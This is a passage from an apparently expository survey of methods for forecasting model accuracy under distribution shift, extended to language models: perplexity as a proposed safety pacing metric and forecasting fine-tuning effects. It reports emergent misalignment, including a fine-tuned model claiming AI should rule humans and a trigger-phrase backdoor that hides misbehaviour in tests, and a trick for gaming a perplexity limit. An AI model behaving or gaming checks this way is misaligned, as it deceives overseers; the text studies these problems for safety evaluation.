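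Many Bayesian approximations that need less computation avoid this problem because they do not reproduce the full spread of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues also reduced it by giving a narrow prior to the weights on directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. On photographs from a different collection, their Bayesian networks were more accurate than a single ordinary network but less accurate than an average of ten ordinary networks.

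### Held-out sets that imitate the shift

A developer can often break such ties by changing what the held-out set contains. A random split can put the same patients, hospitals and dates in both the training and held-out data. Holding out whole groups tests whether the model works on groups it wasn't trained on.

| What the developer holds out | What the score estimates | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
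| Random tissue patches | Accuracy on more patches from the same slides | Any new slide, patient or hospital |
| All patches from some patients | Accuracy on new patients at the same hospitals | A new hospital |
| All patches from some hospitals | Accuracy at a similar new hospital | A hospital unlike those in the data |
| All patches after a certain date | Accuracy in the next period | A sudden change, or a longer delay before use |

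*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, where a domain is a source of data such as a hospital. With $d$ domains, a developer trains $d$ models with the same settings, leaves a different domain out of each, and averages their accuracies on the domains left out. The developer then chooses the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all $d$ domains.

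Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation has the same justification as leave-one-out cross-validation, with domains in place of examples. If the available domains and the new one are independent draws from a single distribution over domains, the average accuracy across held-out domains is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on a new domain after training on $d-1$ others. The assumption fails if the new domain is unusual, like the fifth Dutch hospital.

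Even if the assumption holds, a few domains give only a rough forecast. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a dataset of pictures in four styles, training networks on three styles and testing them on the fourth. Accuracy was 88.1% on art, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches, an average of about 86%. If accuracy varies normally between styles, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth style would run from about 53% to the maximum of 100%. More pictures in the same four styles would hardly narrow the interval.

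The held-out domains also have to contain the change that will occur in deployment. In a common test, researchers colour handwritten digits so that the colour usually indicates the label. Suppose it does so for 90% of digits in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in deployment. A classifier that uses only colour would average 85% on the first two domains and score 10% after release, so holding out either of those domains would not expose the problem.

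*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a training experiment that supports this. The gap between accuracy on the worst domain and on a typical one was large when the added domain linked colours to labels in the usual direction, but much smaller when the link was reversed. In the example with models A and B, even a few labelled examples with $x_2 = -x_1$ would show which model to release.

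When data change over time, the gap between the training data and the held-out data should be about as long as the gap between the training data and the model's use. Testing a model on records from 2023 after training it on records up to 2022 estimates its accuracy one year ahead, and accuracy after three years may be lower. The test also assumes that the data keep changing at a similar pace. For the clinical models whose diagnosis codes changed with the pandemic, tests on data from before 2020 would have given little warning.

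A developer who uses a held-out domain to choose a model needs a second held-out domain to estimate the model's accuracy, because the selection inflates the model's score on the first, as it did at the fourth Dutch hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend strictly limiting access to the test domain. When they used it to choose settings, they allowed only 20 comparisons per method and trained every model for a fixed number of steps.

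If no suitable domain exists, a developer can sometimes simulate the shift. Tan and colleagues recommend testing a classifier before release under several strengths of provenance shift in both directions. The results apply only to the kind of shift simulated. Among the 100 BERT models, D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between accuracies on different stress tests, so a model chosen for its tolerance of spelling errors could still rely heavily on shared words.

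## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled deployment inputs

Held-out accuracy does not depend on the deployment inputs. A developer who has a sample of those inputs, even without labels, can run the model on them and see how its predictions differ from those on held-out data. Several methods turn this difference into an estimate of accuracy. Most of them use the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its most probable class.

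### Thresholds on confidence

A model is calibrated if its predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy, so a developer could estimate its accuracy by averaging its confidence on the deployment inputs. But networks calibrated on held-out data often become overconfident after a distribution shift, which makes this estimate too high.

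Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which replaces the average with a count:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled held-out data.
2. Choose a threshold such that the share of held-out predictions with confidence above it equals that accuracy.
3. Run the model on the deployment inputs. The share of predictions above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.

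Suppose a network classifies ten held-out tissue patches, eight of them correctly, and ten unlabelled patches from a new hospital.

| | Confidences, highest first | Average | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.68, 0.57 | 0.864 | 8 |
| New hospital | 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55 | 0.790 | 6 |

Any threshold between 0.68 and 0.81 leaves eight held-out patches above it. At 0.75, six of the new patches are above the threshold, so ATC predicts 60% accuracy. Average confidence predicts 79%.

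The threshold can have mistakes above it and correct predictions below it, as long as there are equally many of each. Suppose the network's two held-out mistakes have confidences of 0.86 and 0.57. Then one mistake (0.86) is above the threshold and one correct prediction (0.68) is below it, so they cancel in the accuracy estimate. ATC assumes that they will also cancel after the shift.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler correction, the difference of confidences, which subtracts the drop in average confidence from held-out accuracy. Here it gives 80 − (86.4 − 79.0) = 72.6%. The estimate is correct if the network is equally overconfident on the held-out and deployment inputs. Guillory and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on four natural shifts, where held-out accuracy was 23 percentage points too high on average.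 They fitted a regression on artificially altered photographs to predict accuracy. Using the difference of confidences as its input cut the error of the estimates by nearly half compared with other measures of shift.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods after rescaling each network's confidences to match its held-out accuracy. On natural shifts from ImageNet, the mean absolute error was 6.0 points for average confidence, 5.8 for the difference of confidences and 0.8 for the better version of ATC. ATC's error rose to between 7 and 18 points on four datasets where the deployment images showed unfamiliar subtypes of a known class, such as huskies after training on golden retrievers, though the other methods had larger errors.

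They also proved that ATC works in one simple case. A linear classifier uses a reliable feature and a shortcut, and the shift changes only how often the shortcut points to the right class. The classifier makes mistakes and low-confidence predictions only on examples where the shortcut is misleading, so both increase in proportion to the number of such examples. If the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy.

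The proof holds only if the classifier makes some use of the reliable feature. In the coloured digits of the previous section, a classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of held-out digits and 10% of deployment digits. If each colour is as common in deployment as in the held-out data, the classifier's confidences do not change, so ATC and the difference of confidences would both still predict 85% accuracy.

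### Agreement between models

Another group of methods compares the predictions of several models. The simplest uses the share of inputs on which two networks disagree to estimate their error. This estimate is too low if the networks make the same mistakes.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of networks make the same prediction on held-out data and on shifted data. On datasets where the networks' accuracies before and after the shift lie on a line, the agreement rates also lie on a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. The agreement rates do not lie on a line when the accuracies don't. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a developer can fit the agreement line and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the held-out data.

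For example, one pair of networks might agree on 90% of held-out inputs and 80% of deployment inputs, and another pair on 80% and 68%. On the probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.25. A network with 95% held-out accuracy should then score about 87.5% in deployment. A real application would use many pairs, but they can come from one training run. Baek and colleagues used only saved checkpoints of a single network to predict its accuracy on two shifted datasets, with mean errors of 2.2 and 3.6 percentage points.

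Their full method had a mean error between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points on eight shifts where the linear relationship held. It did not hold on the Dutch hospital data ($R^2$ was 0.23 for agreement), where the error was 5.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for ATC and 13.6 for the difference of confidences. Unlike those two methods, the agreement line lets a developer check before release whether the plotted points are too scattered to fit a line.

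It is not obvious why agreement should follow the same line as accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes and intercepts did not match for other kinds of model, such as random forests. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, studied the question in random features regression, measuring disagreement as the mean squared difference between two models' predictions. They proved that, under certain conditions, disagreement and error follow lines with the same slope but possibly different intercepts.

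Splitting the error into two parts suggests why. Suppose random variation in training gives a model's predictions a variance of $V$ on held-out data, and the shift multiplies this variance by 1.5. Two independently trained models then have a disagreement of $2V$ before the shift and $3V$ after it. The squared error is $V$ plus a part that is the same for every model, say 0.2 before the shift and 0.5 after it. The error after the shift is therefore $1.5V + 0.5$, which is 1.5 times the earlier error plus 0.2. Both lines have a slope of 1.5, but the intercept is 0.2 for error and 0 for disagreement. A developer who used the disagreement line to predict error would underestimate it by 0.2 and could not detect this from the unlabelled data.

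Agreement is also uninformative if all the models rely on the same shortcut. Two classifiers that use only colour would agree on every digit before and after the shift. A perfect classifier based on shape would agree with them on 85% of held-out digits but only 10% of deployment digits. This drop in agreement would be a clear warning, although the developer could not tell from the predictions which classifier had failed.

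### Matching predictions to expected labels

After a distribution shift, a network often predicts some classes far too frequently. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) introduces confidence optimal transport (COT), which uses this imbalance as evidence of error. COT assumes that the classes are as common in deployment as in training, and assigns labels to the predictions in those proportions at the lowest total cost. With two classes, the cost of a label is one minus the probability that the network gave it. The estimated error is the average cost.

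In the ten-patch example, suppose half of the training patches showed cancer, but the network predicts cancer for eight of the ten new patches, all except the two with the lowest confidence. COT has to assign five healthy labels. Two go to the patches the network predicted to be healthy. The other three go to the least confident cancer predictions, which raises their costs from 0.34, 0.28 and 0.21 to 0.66, 0.72 and 0.79. The average cost over all ten patches is 0.344, so the estimated accuracy is 65.6%.

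Average confidence is the same calculation with each prediction matched to its own most probable class. That match always has the lowest cost, so COT never predicts a smaller error than average confidence does. The variant COTT counts the costs above a threshold chosen on held-out data. If the held-out predictions are evenly split between the classes, the threshold in this example can be 0.25. Five of the ten costs exceed it, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

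The five methods give estimates from 50% to 79% for the same ten predictions. Lu and colleagues compared the accuracy of these methods' estimates on real data, and included the simple disagreement between two networks in the comparison. The table entries are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC (entropy version) | COT | COTT |
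|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Objects of unfamiliar subtypes (Nonliving-26) | 31.4 | 30.5 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Dutch hospitals | 9.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COTT estimated error most accurately on the first three shifts but overestimated it on the online comments, where the class frequencies changed. The same would happen at a hospital that treats more cancer patients. If eight of the ten new patches showed cancer, the network could classify all ten correctly and COT would still predict 34% error. COT also needs more data than ATC. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, recommend at least 2,000 deployment inputs,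 and COT worked best with ten or more per class.

### Matrix norms and newer methods

Other scores summarize the whole matrix of predicted probabilities, which has one row per input and one column per class. One is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, scaled to have a maximum of 1. For two inputs and two classes, it is 1 if the network confidently predicts a different class for each input, 0.71 if it confidently predicts the same class for both, and 0.5 if it gives every class a probability of one half. A high value requires predictions that are confident and spread over the classes. MaNo, a related score, uses a different norm and converts the network's raw outputs into probabilities differently.

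Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 such scores and found the nuclear norm the most reliable, both for one model on many datasets and for many models on one dataset. Converting the nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate, though, requires labelled data from other shifts.

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) works directly with the network's raw outputs and learns from held-out data in which regions the network tends to be right. One version's accuracy estimate was off by 0.6 points on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 4.6 for ATC. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, both versions were off by about 7 points, compared with 2.4 for COT. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each class separately, which also allows it to estimate AUC. *Learning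 to Evaluate* (2026) trains a predictor of accuracy on labelled examples of past shifts, and *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) applies optimal transport to radar.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that without assumptions about the shift, estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the deployment data. The argument has five steps:

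1. Give the developer perfect knowledge of the training distribution $P(x,y)$ and of the deployment inputs $Q(x)$. Only the rule $Q(y \mid x)$ is unknown.
2. Suppose that two different rules are both still possible. On some inputs, they give the labels different probabilities.
3. Choose a classifier that, on each of those inputs, predicts a label that is more probable under the second rule than under the first. It is then more accurate if the second rule is true.
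4. The developer has the same information in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate in both. At least one of the estimates is wrong.
5. A method can therefore be right for every classifier only if the assumptions leave a single possible rule. A developer who knows that rule also knows the best predictor, which is to choose the most probable label for each input.

Assuming either covariate shift or a change in class frequencies can be enough to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs, but a developer has to know which one applies. Suppose half of the training patches show cancer, and a dark stain appears on 90% of cancerous patches and 30% of healthy ones. A classifier that predicts cancer for every dark patch has an error of 20%. At a new hospital, 84% of the unlabelled patches are dark, which either kind of shift could produce. If the probability of cancer given a dark or a pale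 patch is unchanged, the error there is 23%. If instead cancer has become more common and dark stains are as frequent within each class as before, the error is 12%.

The proof relies on a specially constructed classifier, so it does not rule out methods that work for the networks people train and the shifts that occur in practice. Experiments are needed to determine how often such methods work.

### Results on 29 datasets

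The broadest test so far is ODP-Bench, published in October 2025. Yu and colleagues ran 10 algorithms on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the Spearman correlation between an algorithm's scores and the models' true accuracies. Earlier papers often compared only models with the same architecture and reported correlations above 0.95. Yu and colleagues mixed architectures, a harder test that is closer to the choice a developer faces.

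The table groups the datasets by type of shift and averages the correlations within each group. The last column covers all ten algorithms.

| Type of shift (datasets) | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement | COT | COTT | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption (4) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Image style (5) | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
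| Data collection (8) | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Camera location (3) | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Time or region (2) | 0.43 | −0.26 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Image background (1) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Laboratory batch (1) | 0.98 | −0.74 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Images chosen to fool networks (1) | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
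| Demographics, online comments (1) | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.82 | −0.35 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Worst subgroup (3) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.89 | −0.85 | −0.05 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do well on synthetic corruptions, which most earlier papers used as their test, and generally fail on natural shifts. That is fair for the ten algorithms as a group but understates how well the best four did. Agreement had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. Neighbourhood invariance, which checks whether predictions stay the same after small changes to an image, exceeded 0.7 on 15 of 27. The other six, including the nuclear norm that Deng and colleagues preferred, each exceeded 0.7 on at most seven datasets.

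Some of these successes improve little on held-out accuracy as a predictor. ATC and agreement both reach 0.99 on the newly collected ImageNet test set. Miller and colleagues had found an almost perfectly linear relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy on that dataset, so ranking the models by held-out accuracy would probably have worked about as well.

On the Dutch hospital data, a harder test, the correlation was −0.64 for agreement, −0.51 for the difference of confidences, 0.30 for ATC and 0.80 for COT. A developer who picked agreement for its good overall record would have ranked the models in roughly reverse order, unless they had taken the scattered agreement line as a warning.

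All the methods performed poorly on the three worst-subgroup datasets. One of them tests face classifiers on blond men after training them on data in which most blond people were women. The networks confidently misclassify these men because they have learned to associate blond hair with women. COT has a further problem because each of these test sets contains only one class. When a network correctly gives every image the same label, COT counts the predicted class proportions as wrong, so it ranks the best networks last. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair to COT.

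Two further results matter for choosing a model. Most algorithms, though not ATC, ranked large vision transformers less accurately than smaller convolutional networks. In one comparison on the dataset with shifted backgrounds, ATC's correlation was 0.95 over all the models but only 0.46 among those it ranked highest.

### Getting a sample before release

Besides archived data, a developer can get deployment inputs from a pilot. A hospital might run the network on incoming slides for a month without showing the results to anyone, while pathologists work as before. A company that replaces an older model can use the inputs its users sent to that model. (For language models, developers also build evaluations from such traffic, which the next section covers.)

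Old records sometimes include labels, but often only for selected cases. If doctors took biopsies only from patients who looked ill, the records contain no confirmed diagnoses for the rest. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) develops an estimator that corrects for both this selection and covariate shift. On intensive-care records, it tracked the true loss better than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. It assumes that selection depended only on recorded features, which is false if doctors also acted on something they saw but did not write down.

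A pilot can also involve several kinds of change at once. The new hospital may have both older patients and a scanner that saves images incorrectly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about the source of the change, and it studies cases where population changes and data faults occur together.

A sample collected before release can't include changes that the release causes. Baek and colleagues give the example of robots, whose actions change what they later see, and Liu and colleagues that of online services, where users' interactions change the stream of data. People may send harder questions once they trust a system, or reword their requests to get the answers they want. Accuracy can then fall after release even if the estimate from the pilot was correct.

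## Forecasting language model behaviour in deployment

The models in earlier sections chose from a short list of labels or predicted a number. A language model writes open-ended text, and its developer cares about things that no answer key covers, such as whether it gives harmful advice or falsely reports that it has finished a task. Let $b(x,y)$ equal 1 if the response $y$ to a prompt $x$ shows some such behaviour, and 0 otherwise. The developer wants to know how often the behaviour will occur after release:

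$$R_Q = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}[b(x,y)].$$

Here $Q$ is the distribution of prompts after release, and $y$ is the text the model generates. Log loss instead measures the probability the model assigns to text someone else wrote, so a model can have very low log loss and still generate harmful text.

Several of the earlier methods are also impractical for large language models. WAIC and the marginal likelihood require a posterior over the weights, which is infeasible to compute for models this large. Importance weighting requires an estimate of how the mix of prompts will change, which is hard to make because users can type anything. Held-out loss remains easy to compute, and in late 2026 it became the subject of a public dispute between AI companies.

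### Held-out loss as a yardstick

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for the good ones. The model's average log loss per token on held-out text after pretraining is called log-perplexity, and its exponential is perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

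In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He also published OpenAI's figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are in nats, the perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

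*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes 13 models that OpenAI scored on a fixed held-out set from its own codebase. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analysed the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

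Two indices that combine many capability tests show no matching break. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, who say that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example by reasoning step by step. Such reasoning can raise test scores while the loss after pretraining hardly changes. In *gw's Shortform*, the online commenter gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation for the acceleration itself, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the sudden improvement may be that delayed progress arriving all at once.

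The measurements also have technical problems. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The figures may not correct for that change. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model with the same total loss has a higher loss per token, for example 1.00 instead of 0.90. That 0.10 difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

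Mowshowitz also points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, and he attributes nearly all of the progress to reasoning and other training done after pretraining. A forecast based on loss alone would not have predicted this progress.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's loss curve. But he objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

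*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

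Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by raising the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some of the text. A less drastic trick would be to add a meaningless token to the vocabulary, give it half the probability at every step, and block it whenever the model writes. The model would produce the same text as before, but its loss would rise by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A model at 0.76 would then score 1.45 and look much weaker than GPT-3.5.

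Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, with outside auditors checking for such tricks. Gaming matters less than Kaplan's first objection for a developer who wants an honest forecast of its own model.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and reward rules used in that stage) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Pretraining loss contains no information about flaws that later training introduces. Kaplan would track the loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

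### What an average over text hides

A single loss depends on the choice of text, even as a measure of prediction. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that reports perplexity separately for many domains of text, because good prediction in one domain need not carry over to another. Suppose a held-out set is 90% web pages and 10% medical text. If a new model lowers the loss on web pages from 2.5 to 2.4 but raises it on medical text from 2.0 to 2.5, the average still improves from 2.45 to 2.41, which would mislead a developer of a medical assistant. OpenAI's figures come from its own code, which is even less like a patient's questions than this held-out set is.

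Many public benchmarks resemble the training data, so they may test new situations less well than they seem to. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compared models pretrained on different collections of text and measured how surprising a benchmark's words are, given how often each word occurs in the training text. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words in one training collection and one in 100,000 in another, each appearance in the benchmark adds 2.3 nats more surprise under the second. Models scored higher on benchmarks whose words were less surprising. A high benchmark score may therefore reflect familiar vocabulary, which makes it weaker evidence of how a model will perform for users who write about unfamiliar subjects. Developers could easily run the same word count on a sample of users' prompts, though it would not show whether the model's answers are honest.

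Log loss and accuracy can also rank two models differently. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident new model will have lower perplexity than the old one only if its accuracy rises by enough to offset the larger loss on its mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 80% | 85% |
| Probability on the correct answer when right | 0.90 | 0.99 |
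| Probability on the correct answer when wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average log loss | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Model B answers more questions correctly but has a worse log loss. At the same level of confidence, it would need about 88.4% accuracy to match model A's loss. Which model is the better product depends on how much a confident mistake harms the user, which log loss measures only roughly.

### Emergent misalignment

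Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is a harder test for held-out loss. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave none.

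Held-out loss on the coding examples could not have shown that the model had become harmful in general. It measures how well the model predicts more insecure code, so it falls when fine-tuning succeeds. Fine-tuning could have produced a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves normally, or one that is harmful in general. If both assign the same probabilities to the code, they have the same held-out loss, so the problem is underspecified. If general harmfulness is the simpler solution, the learning coefficient argument would suggest that training favours it, but the loss would not show which model training had produced.

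One control experiment supports this reading. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. The two copies learned to write the same answers, but the apparent intention behind the answers differed. A low loss on those answers would have looked equally reassuring in both cases.

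A developer could have found the problem in minutes by asking the fine-tuned model a few unrelated questions. But even that test can fail if the misalignment depends on the prompt. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to other questions almost only when the phrase was present, so it would have seemed normal in a test without it.

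### Training a model to forecast its own fine-tuning

It is more useful to know a dataset's effect before fine-tuning on it than after. One approach that takes little compute is to put some of the training examples in the model's prompt and see how it answers other questions. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program report that this generally predicts the effect of fine-tuning poorly outside the subject of the examples, and that emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not with examples in the prompt. They therefore trained a model to make better forecasts.

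They used 100 areas of advice, such as careers, education and finance, with examples of slightly harmful advice in each. One training step works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad advice in one area, for example careers.
2. Ask this copy a question from another area, such as how much to invest, and record its answer.
3. Show the original model some of the career examples in its prompt, together with the investment question.
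4. Train the original model to give the answer that the fine-tuned copy gave.

The researchers split the areas into two halves and trained on all 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs from the first half. They tested the forecasts on pairs that included at least one area from the second half. Another language model graded how harmful each forecast and real answer was, from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the typical difference between the two grades.

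They compared the trained model with the untrained one and with two baselines made from real results. One baseline kept the right question area but shuffled the fine-tuning areas, and the other did the reverse. A model with 4 billion parameters beat all of these, but one with 0.5 billion did worse than both shuffled baselines.

The smaller model's failure is less informative than it looks. For that model, the baseline that ignored the fine-tuning area was almost perfect, which means the choice of fine-tuning data hardly affected its answers. A forecaster had little to learn beyond the average answer to each type of question, and the model got even that average wrong.

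The larger model's success is also limited because anyone who has seen a few cases of bad advice spreading from one area to another can guess that it will spread to a third. The researchers tried to make the task harder by using trivia and personal preferences, and a 14-billion-parameter model again did well. But these links were still partly predictable, such as the one between dreaming of being an artist and handling stress with creative activities.

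In one example, the researchers fine-tuned a model to call places by the German names they had before the Second World War, such as Danzig, and then asked it which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive. Its answers referred to Poland and Germany. The untrained forecaster predicted Ukraine and Russia, and the trained one predicted Belgium and Montenegro. Both forecasts were wrong, though the trained forecaster had learned from quite different subjects.

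The researchers also tried and failed to reproduce several kinds of unexpected generalization, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. They suspect that the models were too small. The method therefore has not yet been tested on the surprising cases for which a developer would most want a forecast. It also requires a lot of training to set up, since each area in the training half needs its own fine-tuned copy, though forecasts for new datasets would then take little computation.

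### Checking how a model reached its answer

The forecasts so far use only the text a model produces. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal computation in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They reasoned that a model will probably answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly if it still uses the procedure that works on familiar ones.

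One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The correct procedure has two intermediate results, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. For a task with a single intermediate result, their method, called counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. Find the part of the network's internal activity that carries the intermediate result. To test a candidate, swap that part between two prompts and check whether the answer changes as the procedure predicts.
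2. Run the network on the new prompt, for instance one with prices in lira instead of dollars, and copy the same part of its activity.
3. Insert the copy into the network while it processes familiar prompts that it normally answers correctly.
4. Count how often the network then gives the answer it gave to the new prompt. The higher the share, the more likely that answer is to be right.

If the inserted part produces the same answer in 19 of 20 familiar prompts, the score is 0.95. A score of 0.55 (11 of 20) suggests that the network reached its answer to the new prompt in some other way. When there are several intermediate results, the method tests each one separately and works out the expected answer from the procedure. The method doesn't require the correct answer to the new prompt.

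Huang and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. One was the model's confidence in the first tokens of its answer. The other was a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize correct answers from the network's activity at the end of the prompt. The table gives each method's AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, first on ordinary prompts and then on changed ones. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

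| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between bounds, new currency format | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, names in another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, prompt rephrased | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

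The probe's results show why a predictor should not be chosen by its score on ordinary prompts. On price questions, it was the best of the three predictors before the change and no better than confidence afterwards. Many features of a network's activity correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts, but Huang and colleagues found that few still do after a change, and that those few tend to be the ones the network uses to produce its answer. Across five tasks with two changes each, counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight of the ten cases.

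These results are good, but they cover a narrow kind of shift. Each change left the correct procedure intact, so the experiments resemble covariate shift. The method also requires someone to know the procedure. For exam questions ranging from law to algebra, the researchers knew little beyond the multiple-choice format, and the method did only slightly better than confidence. The procedure for answering an open-ended question honestly is hard to specify.

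The AUC also does not predict accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested each method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas the real accuracy on changed prompts ranged from 55% to 96%. A developer could use the score to send doubtful answers to a person for review, but would still need to calibrate it on labelled examples to estimate overall accuracy.

### Tests built from user traffic

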